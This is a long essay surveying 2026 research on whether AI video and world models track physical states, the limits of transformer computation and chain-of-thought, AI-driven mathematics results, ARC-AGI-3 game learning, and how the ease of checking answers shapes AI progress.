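A simulator's videos have to be correct as well as believable. If a robot's gripper closes beside a piece of fruit, a video in which it lifts the fruit may look perfect and still be wrong. Most tests score each video separately, so they cannot detect when a model generates the same believable future for two scenes with opposite outcomes.

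### Nearly identical scenes with opposite futures

*The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents FlipTest, a set of 300 such pairs from 25 tasks. In one pair, a 20-centimetre cube rests near the edge of a desk. Its centre of mass is 2.9 centimetres inside the edge in one picture, so it stays, and 2.9 centimetres past the edge in the other, so it falls. Other pairs depend on whether a ball fits into a pipe or which way a seesaw tips. Ten tasks use simulated scenes, and a physics engine confirmed the outcome of each. The other 15 use 300 realistic pictures, but only 59 of these come from filmed events. The rest are edited photographs or synthetic stills.

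Each of 11 video models received a picture and a prompt that named the possible outcomes but not what decides between them. Two vision-language models, which answer questions about images and videos, then judged which outcome each video showed. A pair counted as solved only if both judges found the right outcome in both videos. Random guessing would solve 25% of pairs. The best video model, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, solved 31.3% of the realistic pairs and 5.3% of the simulated ones, an average of 18.3%. No model solved more of the simulated pairs.

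A model can score below chance by ignoring the difference between the pictures. Suppose it shows the cube falling with probability p, whichever picture it receives. To solve the pair, it has to show the cube staying in one video and falling in the other:

probability of solving the pair = (1 − p) × p

This is 25% when p is 0.5, but only 9% when p is 0.9. A model that always shows a fall solves no pairs, even though half of its videos are right. Unclear videos lower the score further. The table adds up the results of all 11 models.

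| Result for a pair | Realistic pairs | Simulated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Same outcome in both videos | 912 | 857 |
| Outcomes differ, both right | 307 | 60 |
| Outcomes differ, not both right | 55 | 42 |
| A video is unclear, or the judges disagree | 376 | 691 |

When the models showed different outcomes within a simulated pair, they were right only slightly more often than wrong. On realistic pairs they were right 307 times and wrong 55 times, so they do respond to something relevant there. Luo and colleagues attribute the better result to familiar visual cues, such as a cup visibly hanging over the edge of a table.

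A model could also solve pairs by changing its prediction whenever anything in the picture changes. To check for this, the researchers made groups of four simulated scenes at equal intervals, in which only the middle step crosses the physical boundary. A model that tracks the state should change its prediction at the middle step and not at the outer two:

selective sensitivity = rate of change at the middle step − rate of change at the outer steps

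All 11 video models scored between −0.07 and +0.07, and none of these scores was clearly different from zero. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a vision-language model that answered in words from the same pictures, scored +0.46 because it changed its answer at 61% of middle steps and 15% of outer ones.

The strictest test moved an object through 30 positions across the boundary. The three video models tested this way showed the event almost equally often on both sides, with a difference of at most 0.06, compared with 0.58 and 0.62 for two vision-language models. The video models' responses were flat even at the far ends of the range, where the scenes differ most, so imprecise measurement can't be the whole explanation.

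### Perception, dynamics and rendering

To generate the right video, a model has to read the state of the scene (perception), predict what happens next (dynamics) and draw the result (rendering). Luo and colleagues compared video models with systems that skip or separate some of these steps to find out which step fails.

Gemini 4 Argon, a vision-language model that answered in words without having to draw anything, solved 87.3% of the realistic pairs. It correctly judged 74.2% of the pictures in the sweeps across the boundary, with most of its errors close to the boundary. When the same model wrote and ran programs to measure the image, it solved 93.3% of the realistic pairs and correctly judged more than 99% of the sweep pictures. Also giving it a physics engine changed only 4 of 761 answers. The pictures therefore contain the information needed, and the dynamics in these tasks are easy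 once the state is measured.

The researchers then added the correct outcome to the video models' prompts, for example "the box tips over the edge and falls to the floor". Gemini Omni Flash's score rose from 18.3% to 73.7% (86.7% on realistic pairs and 60.7% on simulated ones). Only one judge scored this test, but that explains little of the gain, since using that judge alone with the original prompts would have raised the model's score on realistic pairs only from 31.3% to 34.7%. The model can render most of the correct outcomes but usually doesn't produce them unless the prompt describes them. It still failed on about a quarter of the pairs, so rendering is a second weakness.

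Luo and colleagues conclude that video models fail mainly at reading the state of a scene. But a model that is told the outcome no longer has to read the state or predict what happens next, so the gain could come from skipping either step. A prompt that gave the measurement without the outcome, such as "the cube's centre of mass is 2.9 centimetres past the edge", would help separate the two explanations. Probes could also test whether the network encodes the overhang but fails to use it.

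The success of Gemini 4 Argon does not show whether computing power, training methods or data limits video models, because it differs from them in its objective, its training data and probably its compute. It may also have learned from text that an object falls when its centre of mass is unsupported.

### Size, compute and physical accuracy

Larger and newer models did only slightly better on FlipTest. Cosmos3-Super solved 13.7% of the pairs, compared with 10.7% for the smaller Cosmos3-Nano and 10.3% for the earlier Cosmos-Predict2.5. The open generator Wan2.2 solved 14.0%, as did a version with extra training on reasoning. Two models made for robotics solved 8.0% and 6.3%. These comparisons are weak evidence against scaling because the released models differ in more than size. A model must also get both videos right to solve a pair, so the score can hide gradual improvement.

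Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, measured physical accuracy on a continuous scale. They compared two objects in the same video, which avoids having to know the camera's distance or the true speed of the footage. For example, two blocks of different mass that start together on identical slopes should reach the bottom together. If a and b are two quantities that should be equal, such as the arrival times, the score is

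1 − |a − b| / (|a| + |b|)

A video in which both blocks take the same time scores 1, and one in which one block takes four times as long as the other scores 0.4. For projectiles and collisions, the score is the share of scenes in which the distances are in the right order.

Thozhiyoor and colleagues tested six video generators. All scored around 0.8 on a standard measure of visual quality, but none averaged more than 0.42 on physics. Average physics scores rose with size in both families they tested, although they conclude that making a network larger does not improve its physical consistency. Wan2.2 rose from 0.205 with 5 billion parameters to 0.419 with 14 billion, and Cosmos-2.5 from 0.148 with 2 billion to 0.199 with 14 billion. The larger Wan model did much better on sliding, rolling and falling objects but slightly worse on momentum, where every model scored below 0.08.

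Vision-language models did not do well either when asked whether videos obeyed the same relations. The best was right 66% of the time, and most were close to 50%. Their success on FlipTest therefore may not extend to judging how two objects move over time.

The Decoder's *New benchmark confirms AI video generators look stunning but still can't reason* reports on another test, which examined how generators continue a scene. Commercial systems scored about twice as high as open ones on the main measure of reasoning. Scale may explain the difference, but so could better data or training methods.

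Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) controlled these differences in *Scaling Video Generation for Reasoning* by training their own networks. Each video shows nine turns of a 2 × 2 × 2 Rubik's Cube that starts out solved. The network receives the first picture and the list of turns, and has to generate the rest. Only three faces are visible, so the network has to keep track of stickers that move out of sight and return. The researchers could generate as many new videos as they liked and chose the turns at random, so neither a shortage of data nor skewed data limited the networks.

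The networks ranged in size from 20 million to a billion parameters, and each was scored on how often it got every visible sticker right after a turn. Compute is measured in petaflop-days, each about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations.

| Parameters | Training | Compute | All visible stickers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | video only | about 0.1 | 44.6% |
| 1 billion | video only | about 0.1 | 0.3% |
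| 1 billion | video only | 3.14 | 83.7% |
| 550 million | video only | 1.33 | 67.1% |
| 20 million | video and sticker colours | 0.0445 | 67.3% |

The large network eventually did best, which supports the view that compute is the main limit. But a lower loss did not always mean a better model of the cube. After 1.5 million videos, the billion-parameter network had a lower loss than the 70-million-parameter one but got all visible stickers right only 3.7% of the time, compared with 41.0% for the smaller network. Networks learned to draw a convincing cube long before they learned where the colours go. For a network of a given size, more data eventually stopped helping much. A network with 120 million parameters improved only from 48.1% to 49.3% when trained on 8 million videos instead of 5 million.

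The training method had effects just as large. In the last row of the table, the network also had to predict the colours of all 24 stickers, and it used these predictions to guide the video. With the same videos, this raised the 20-million-parameter network's score from 31.1% to 67.3%, matching a much larger network that used about 30 times as much compute. Architecture also mattered among networks with about 95 million parameters and a million training videos, where one with ten wide layers scored 37.2% and one with 22 narrow layers scored 3.7%. The wide network scored 0.8% when it generated all the frames jointly instead of in order.

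The cube's rules are not hard to learn. A network with only 2.8 million parameters that predicted sticker colours directly, without generating video, was right 99.9% of the time after 20 turns. Learning the same rules from pixels takes far more compute. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their sticker labels may not carry over to other settings, and ordinary footage has no such labels.

### Robot simulators

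A robot could use a video model to try out actions before carrying them out, but the model has to predict the result of a particular sequence of movements, including clumsy ones. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recorded human hands and two kinds of robot picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. It gave seven video models the first frame and the recorded movements, then compared the generated videos with what really happened.

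The models tracked the arm much better than the objects it handled. On one of the robots, Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 out of 100 for how well the arm's position matched the recording, and 45.4 for the objects. IRASim, a model designed for robots, scored 78.8 and 29.1. Every model showed this gap, on both robots and on human hands. The arm is easier because the input already specifies its motion, whereas the model has to infer an object's motion from the contact.

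A model can therefore match the arm well and still show the wrong result. In one example, a model placed everything nearly where it should be but left a drawer open that the robot had closed. In another, the real gripper missed the fruit, but the model showed a successful grasp. The benchmark's score for physical outcomes averages over successful and failed attempts, so it does not measure how often models show failed attempts as successes.

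Errors also build up over time, as they did in the predicted orbits. Cosmos 3's overall score was 54.0 for the first 30 seconds and 26.6 for whole episodes of about two minutes. The score of GE-Sim 2.0, the strongest of the seven, fell only from 73.9 to 63.3. Drawing the planned arm positions onto the image may help GE-Sim 2.0, but it also learned from data on an earlier version of the same robot.

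Skewed training data could explain the false successes. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *DreamTrue* that robot datasets contain too few failures, which biases predictions towards success. In Duan and colleagues' training data for one of the robots, about 20% of the attempts were failed or poor, compared with about 40% failures in the test recordings. A model that ignored the gripper and always showed success would still be correct on about 60% of the test attempts.

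### Repairs that worked

*DreamTrue* reports that further training on altered versions of recorded movements cut the share of videos in which people found faulty interactions from 48% to 6%. The model generated a video for each altered movement. No real recordings of these movements existed, so a second network, trained on human judgements of defects, scored the videos. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the model to raise its scores. The training changed both the range of actions and the objective, so the result does not show which mattered more. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) also trains a model further on altered cases, but checks the outcomes by carrying out the actions.

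*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) gives more direct evidence for the role of coverage. Using 427 hours of data from 210 simulated tasks, Hansen and Wang found that false predictions are concentrated in situations and actions with few training examples. Sampling that takes this coverage into account reduced the false predictions.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Most of the Way There*, started from MiniMax's H3, which had solved only about 14% of the FlipTest pairs. They left its 33 billion parameters unchanged, added new ones equal to 0.34% of the total, and trained those on about 65 hours of robot video. The table shows the effect of each step, measured on a validation set from WorldOracle.

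| Training | Overall score | Physical outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 24.5 | 38.4 |
| Robot video without the movements | 38.7 | 47.9 |
| Robot video with the movements | 52.7 | 60.8 |
| More training at high noise levels | 61.2 | 69.7 |
| Better use of earlier frames | 63.3 | 70.2 |

The low scores in the first two rows are partly unavoidable, since a model without information about how the arm will move cannot predict what the arm will do. The fourth row is a clearer test of the training method. H3 turns random noise into a video by removing the noise in steps. The early, noisiest steps determine the layout and motion, and the later ones fill in details of appearance. Wang and colleagues concentrated training on the noisy steps, which determine whether a gripper makes contact. With the same data and number of parameters, the score for physical outcomes rose by almost nine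 points.

On the official test, the adapted model came first on four of five tracks. In the main test on one robot, it scored 73.5, compared with 73.2 for GE-Sim 2.0 and 55.0 for Cosmos 3, which was reportedly trained on 61,300 hours of data. On long episodes, its scores fell to about 55. H3 had evidently learned much that was useful for simulation from large-scale video training, even though it did badly on FlipTest. The experiment does not show how much of this came from H3's size, because Wang and colleagues did not apply the same method to a smaller generator.

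### Telling the causes apart

Adding failures to the training data can make a robot simulator look better without teaching it to track the gripper. Suppose a model ignores the gripper and shows success as often as it occurred in training. If 80% of the training attempts succeeded, the model shows 80% of real misses as successes. If researchers lower that share to 60%, it shows only 60% of misses as successes, but it shows 40% of real successes as failures, up from 20%. Researchers therefore need to measure both kinds of error. If adding failures lowers both, with total hours and compute unchanged, then the skewed data were limiting the model. If one falls while the other rises, the model is only showing failure more often.

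A similar experiment could test why video models fail FlipTest. Researchers could train three copies of one generator with equal compute: one on more ordinary video, one on additional scenes close to physical boundaries, and one on the original video with an extra objective, such as predicting measurements of the scene. Using a JEPA, which predicts codes instead of pixels, would also change the objective, but researchers would have to read the outcome from its codes. The test should use kinds of boundary missing from all the training data. If training on scenes with cubes and pipes also improved predictions about seesaws, the limit would be the variety of the data. If only the extra objective helped, the limit would be the training method.

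Repeating the experiment with generators of several sizes would test whether compute is the limit. If it is, selective sensitivity should rise steadily as the generators grow, even with ordinary video and the usual training objective. If selective sensitivity stays near zero while the loss keeps falling, the extra compute is improving something other than how well the model tracks the physical state.

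## Can longer computation replace wider experience?

On FlipTest, Gemini 4 Argon got more answers right when it could write and run programs to measure the pictures. It had no extra training and saw no extra scenes, so the gain came from inference compute. If computing power is the main limit, such gains should be large, because a system that reasons, searches and checks its answers can derive much that isn't stated in its training data. The objection is that no amount of computation will recover facts that leave no trace in the data.

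### What one pass can compute

A transformer runs its input once through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. A longer input adds operations that run in parallel, but the number that must happen one after another stays the same. This makes transformers fast to train on parallel hardware, but it also limits what they can compute before producing a token.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that in one pass, a transformer can compute only functions in the class TC⁰ if its internal numbers have a precision of roughly log n bits for an input of n tokens. A problem belongs to TC⁰ if circuits of one fixed depth can solve it at every input length, using gates that test whether enough of their inputs are on. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than real networks use. Merrill and Sabharwal expect similar limits for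 any architecture that can train in parallel on a massive scale.

Tracking five objects appears to lie outside TC⁰. Suppose five cups stand in the order ABCDE, and a network reads a list of swaps, each between two positions, and must give the final order. Swapping positions 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3 gives BCADE, but the same swaps in reverse order give CABDE, so counting how often each swap occurs is not enough. In the 1980s David Barrington proved that this problem is as hard as any in NC¹, a class whose circuits may grow deeper in proportion to the logarithm of the input length. Complexity theorists widely conjecture that NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰. If they are right, no transformer can track five cups through arbitrarily many swaps in one pass, whatever data it was trained on.

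This limit applies to lists of unlimited length. A network can combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which takes 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million. A deep network therefore has enough layers for most lists it will meet. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, found that networks trained by gradient descent learn parallel solutions of this kind for many step-by-step processes. They call these solutions shortcuts, although the solutions can be exactly right, unlike a driving model's rule about brake lights.

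Some processes need only a fixed number of layers. A network can tell whether a lamp is on after many presses of its switch by counting the presses and checking whether the total is even. Algebra also reduces the cup problem to a fixed number of counting steps when there are four cups or fewer, but not when there are five. Solutions that depend on counting can fail outside the training distribution. For example, a network that has only counted to 100 may go wrong at 200. Liu, Ash and colleagues found that the learned shortcuts were brittle on unfamiliar inputs.

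### What written steps add

The task becomes easy if the network writes down the order of the cups after every swap. Each prediction then depends only on the last written order and the next swap. The text serves as memory, and the network runs through all its layers again for each new token. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer can track the five cups, or any other process with finitely many states, using a number of written steps proportional to the length of the input.

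How much a network gains depends on how the number of steps grows with the input length n:

| Written steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | at most problems solvable with memory proportional to log n |
| Proportional to n | any process with finitely many states, including the five cups |
| Up to a fixed power of n | exactly the problems in P, which an ordinary computer solves in such a number of steps |
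| Unlimited | anything a computer can compute |

The second row comes from Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), which shows that a few extra steps add little. Under standard assumptions, a neural network limited to a few extra steps cannot determine whether a route exists between two points on a map of one-way streets. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises the result about P, and *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) covers the unlimited case.

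A looped transformer can add steps without writing them out, by running its internal activity through the same layers repeatedly before it answers. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), such networks can do every deterministic computation that written steps allow, with one loop per written step, and can do additional computations when the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length.

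These theorems show that suitable parameters exist, but training still has to find them. Small errors also accumulate. If a network gets each swap right 99.9% of the time, it gets 1,000 in a row right only 37% of the time. If a checker catches every mistake and the network retries that swap, the network needs about 1,001 attempts on average to complete all 1,000 swaps. Long computation is therefore much more useful when something can check the steps.

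Written steps can replace training examples of long sequences for a world model. A network that has learned the correct rule for a single transition can apply it repeatedly and predict further ahead than any example in its training data. If it has learned the wrong rule, extra steps carry the error into later predictions and do not correct it.

### New results in mathematics

Mathematics suits this approach best, because a theorem follows from axioms that the system already has. A model can write many attempts at a problem, and a program can check the answers or the proofs. Reinforcement learning then makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. AlphaZero learned chess in a similar way, using the rules of the game to determine which attempts succeeded.

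In 2026, models trained to reason at length produced mathematics that no training text contained. Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that among n points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows barely faster than n. In May 2026, OpenAI published a counterexample found by one of these models. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that human researchers adapted the technique a week later to disprove another major conjecture.

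By July, a counterexample that the model Fable helped to find had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. A polynomial map moves every point according to formulas built from sums and products of its coordinates, and its Jacobian determinant measures how it stretches volume around each point. The conjecture was that whenever this determinant is a non-zero constant, another polynomial map can undo the first. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

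OpenAI gave an internal model about 4,000 open problems and on 6 October released results on 372 of them. *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026) says the average computing cost was equivalent to about three hours of reasoning with a publicly available model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports full solutions to 63% of the 372 and special cases for another 27%. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a central conjecture about prime numbers. *The Strange, Dark Tale* (Singal, 2026) quotes the organisations behind the proof-checking language Lean and its main library as having full confidence in the proof.

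djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a whole year was four.

Counterexamples are easy to recognise once found, but they make up a minority of the models' results. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that they made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share, 21%, in the October release.

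These results are strong evidence that computation can replace data that nobody has collected. They are weaker evidence that it can replace breadth, because the models had already learned from an enormous range of human mathematics. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces Alpöge's account of the proof, in which he combined two quite different ideas in a simplified setting before Claude took the argument much further. The proof also builds on a known argument for a related problem. The computation extended broad knowledge, and nobody has shown that a model trained on a narrow part of mathematics could have done the same.

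### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Reinforcement learning can reward only the attempts that a model makes. It might therefore teach the model new methods, or it might only make methods it already had more reliable. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then

chance of solving the problem in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

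In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when allowed one attempt at each, but the original models overtook them when allowed many. The researchers concluded that training had made the models better at choosing among lines of reasoning they could already produce, and had narrowed the range they tried.

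Both results can hold at once. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving each of 100 problems. Training then raises that chance to 90% on 60 of the problems and lowers it to zero on the other 40.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Solved in one attempt | 2% | 54% |
| Solved in at least one of 256 attempts | 99% | 60% |

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) replied in *ProRL* that the training in such studies was too short and its tasks too similar. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions, while keeping it from drifting too far from a periodically updated reference copy. The trained model then solved some kinds of problem that the original could not solve in any number of attempts. The gains were uneven, and on some mathematical tasks where the original was already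 strong, the trained model could solve a narrower range of problems, as Yue and colleagues had found.

The original model may be able to solve a problem even if it fails every attempt in a test. If its chance of success is one in 10,000, it will fail all 256 attempts about 97% of the time. For long proofs, the difference between a tiny chance and no chance loses most of its practical meaning. A model that picks the right idea half the time at each of 100 stages could already write the proof, but it would need about 10³⁰ attempts. Training that makes the proof likely has only sharpened the model in Yue's sense, but it has made a new result possible within a realistic computing budget.

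*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) partly reconciles the two findings. In artificial tasks where the researchers controlled everything the model had seen, reinforcement learning produced real gains when the model had 128 attempts at each problem, but only on problems at the edge of its competence. Reinforcement learning could extend a skill to a new context only if earlier training had included at least a little of that context. The mathematical results of 2026 do not settle the remaining dispute, because a proof does not show what the same model could have done before reinforcement learning. But they make it hard to argue that sharpening existing abilities leads only to familiar answers.

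If Zhang, Neubig and Yue are right, breadth and computation work together. Earlier training supplies the elements, and reinforcement learning combines them and makes the combinations reliable. If an element is completely missing, the model never makes a successful attempt that reinforcement learning could reward.

### Facts that need observation

Suppose a robot has to slide a box across a floor it has never touched, and has no information about the friction. It can work out what would happen for every possible friction, but not which value this floor has. Information theory states the limit exactly. Let W be an unknown fact about the world, D all the data a system has, and f(D) anything it computes from them. Then

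I(W; f(D)) ≤ I(W; D)

where I is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Longer computation can move a system closer to the ceiling on the right, and epiplexity describes how far below it a learner with limited compute may be. Only further observation raises the ceiling. The pump and the panel light were a case where the recording held no information about which drives the other.

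Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* applies the same distinction to the sciences. Mathematics and theoretical computer science are deductive, whereas physics ultimately relies on experiments to choose between theories. The article mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens without producing a realistic quantum theory of gravity. That one failure could have causes other than a lack of experimental data, but even a consistent theory would need to be tested by experiment.

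Computation can still reduce how many observations a system needs. Suppose a machine follows one of 1,000 equally likely rules, and each experiment has two possible outcomes. Testing the rules one at a time takes about 500 experiments on average. A system that computes which experiment would split the remaining rules in half needs about ten. More computation cannot bring the average much below ten, because identifying the rule takes about ten bits of information and each outcome provides at most one.

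### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 measures how much experience a player needs to learn an unfamiliar game. Its turn-based games come without instructions, so the player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. Chollet (2026) reported that people could solve every environment, while the best AI systems scored below 1% as of March 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. One of the common failures it identifies is "True Local Effect, False World Model", in which a model correctly identifies an action's local effect but misinterprets the game as a whole.

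By early September the position had reversed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 99.9% when the model could keep its internal reasoning from one turn to the next. At maximum reasoning effort, the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. It wrote notes in its own shorthand about where objects were, how they interacted and which actions to take next.

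ARC Prize also varied how much the model reasoned and what it could carry forward:

| Reasoning effort | Only visible notes carried forward | Internal reasoning also kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

When the model had only its notes, more reasoning helped a great deal, although, oddly, low effort did worse than none. When it could reuse its earlier work, the amount of reasoning made little difference. Losing that work hurt performance far more than reducing the reasoning at each turn.

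Other developers had reached similar scores on the public games by having a language model write its world model as a program. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, an agent called baseline1 scored 99.0% in July. It builds and verifies such a program, then plans with it. Another agent, Retrodict, scored 99.9%. Before taking another action, it checks each proposed rule against everything recorded in the game so far, and accepts the rule only if it reproduces the whole record. But writing an executable model does not guarantee a high score. DreamTeam, which also did so, had scored only 38.1% in May.

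These agents can easily check their world models against the record of past turns. Because the games are deterministic, a single wrong prediction refutes a rule. But the record covers only what has already happened, so two rules that differ only in an unvisited part of the game will both pass until the agent goes there. In a noisy environment, a wrong prediction may also be due to chance.

GPT-6 Astra thus shows that a system with enough prior knowledge can learn new rules from less experience than most people need. But this ability may not have come from computation alone, because developers have had access to the public games since March, and training on similar games may explain part of the rise in scores. ARC Prize also stresses that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

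### Work that is hard to check

Models do less well on tasks where the quality of an answer is a matter of judgement. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI published a test of six recent models on its own work, graded by hand by its staff. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking them to choose among several drafts would not reliably have helped.

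The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on freelance projects such as architecture, animation and data analysis. People judge whether a client would accept the result as at least as good as a professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best system completed 2.5% of projects when the index first appeared, and Fable 5, since superseded, completed 15.8%. Scores are rising quickly but started from a much lower level than in mathematics.

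In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Fable 5.2 turned a small programmable keyboard into a game console on its first attempt, without public instructions, by reading the code of two apps that control it. The code contained the information the model needed, and computation was enough to extract it. When asked to start a business, the model proposed a newsletter about upcoming public building projects and read the agendas of 201 city and county governments. It could not have deduced what those governments planned to build, and only customers could show whether the business would make money.

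### Extra sampling in video models

Video world models can produce better predictions with more computation but cannot identify which ones are better. In *Sampling Headroom Is Not Selection Gain*, Jiang, Lu and Gao (2026) had three models generate several continuations of each of 192 real physical scenes. They scored the continuations with Physics-IQ, a benchmark that compares generated videos with what really happened. The best of 16 videos scored 9.2 points higher on average than the best of four, so the extra computation had produced better predictions. However, the best videos were picked using these scores, and a working system has to choose before the real outcome is known.

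How much of the gain it keeps depends on its check. Suppose the quality of each video and the score from the check both follow a standard bell curve, with a correlation of ρ between them. Jiang and colleagues prove that

expected quality of the chosen video = ρ × expected quality of the best video

Quality here means the distance above the average video. The check can raise only the part of quality that the score reflects, because the rest is independent of the choice and averages zero. The best of four videos is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 16 is 1.77 above. With ρ = 0.2, four times the computation raises the chosen video's average quality only from 0.21 standard deviations with four candidates to 0.35 with 16.

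The researchers tested several checks on sets of four videos. One measured how much the generator's predictions changed when the researchers slightly altered a finished video, and another used a network trained on human preferences. A third combined the amount of motion with results from earlier scenes, but the researchers chose to highlight it after seeing the scores, which probably makes it look better than it is. For comparison, they gave a final selector information about the real outcome.

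| Physics-IQ score | Wan2.2-5B | ABot-14B | Cosmos3-Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| First video, no selection | 25.1 | 40.5 | 27.7 |
| Generator's own consistency | 25.3 | 41.1 | 31.3 |
| Network trained on preferences | 25.8 | 39.6 | 29.9 |
| Motion and earlier results | 30.8 | 44.0 | 35.0 |
| Information about the real outcome | 32.2 | 45.7 | 36.8 |

The first two checks clearly helped on only one generator, and neither reliably achieved the larger gain available from 16 videos. Jiang and colleagues also tried 12 ways of spending more computation on scenes that looked difficult, but none did better than dividing the same computation evenly. On a set of mathematics problems, though, making more attempts where the first answers disagreed raised accuracy by about 3.6 percentage points over an even division. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, disagreement identified the hard questions, but extra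 attempts at them did not help.

Better checks may exist. Gemini 4 Argon's measuring programs worked well on FlipTest's still pictures, but vision-language models were far less reliable at judging motion in *Principia*.

### How far cheap checks explain the pattern

Defector's *What Gets Left Out Of Math's New Era?* links the abilities of AI systems to how easily an answer can be checked. After the Riemann proof, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky expected the same methods to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". An easy check provides rewards during training without human graders, and during use it identifies the right answer among many attempts. The high pass@k values that Yue and colleagues measured, like the best of 16 videos, are useful in practice only when there is a way to identify the successful attempt.

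Checks do not explain everything, because the necessary information also has to be available. The two conditions separate four kinds of problem:

| | Cheap to check | Costly to check |
|---|---|---|
| Information already available | open problems in mathematics, chess | choosing the main finding of a report, picking the most realistic video |
| Information missing | the rules of a new game, the code of a lock | the long-term effects of a new drug |

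Longer computation helps most in the top left. In the top right, extra attempts already include better answers, which a better way of judging could identify. In the bottom row, a system has to observe or act, and computation can help it choose what to try. New games are easy to learn because a wrong move does little harm and its result appears at once. A drug trial may take years even when the reasoning behind it is good.

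Some results fit this division poorly. About nine in ten of the problems OpenAI posed in October remained unsolved, even though a proof is far easier to check than to find. In software security, where a test can often confirm a flaw, the evidence is mixed. METR's note *Q* (2026) finds that most of the extra flaws disclosed in cURL and OpenSSL in 2026 carry an AI label, but that AI accounts for a small share of the rise in Firefox and Microsoft products. Two Claude models also matched a contractor in one of Epoch's tasks, analysing a data centre, although people had to grade the work.

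Robot control is another partial exception. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1. It beat most systems built to control robots and could do tasks it had not been explicitly trained to do. General knowledge and reasoning can evidently replace some experience with particular physical tasks. But a simulator can check success automatically, and it leaves out much of the friction, wear and variation that a real robot has to learn about through contact.

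Tasks with answers that are easy to check also tend to provide the information needed to solve them, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Mathematics has both features, while much office work has neither, and developers have trained models more heavily on mathematics and code than on most other work. To measure how far computation can replace experience, researchers could train two models with the same total compute, one on a few families of games and the other on many. They would then test both on unfamiliar games, fixing the number of actions and increasing the reasoning allowed at each turn. If the narrowly trained model caught up as it reasoned for longer, computation would be replacing breadth of training. If the models levelled off at different scores, the gap would show what the wider training had contributed. Researchers could then allow more actions to see how much of that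 each model could still learn by playing.

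## Does accuracy in familiar conditions carry over to new ones?

Developers can easily measure a network's accuracy on data like its training data, but people will use it in other conditions. Learning theory gives upper bounds on how much accuracy the network can lose in those conditions, and experiments show how much it usually loses.

### An upper limit on the new error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the standard limit for tasks with two possible answers. For every rule h in the family F that a learner can represent,

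new error of h ≤ old error of h + ½d + λ

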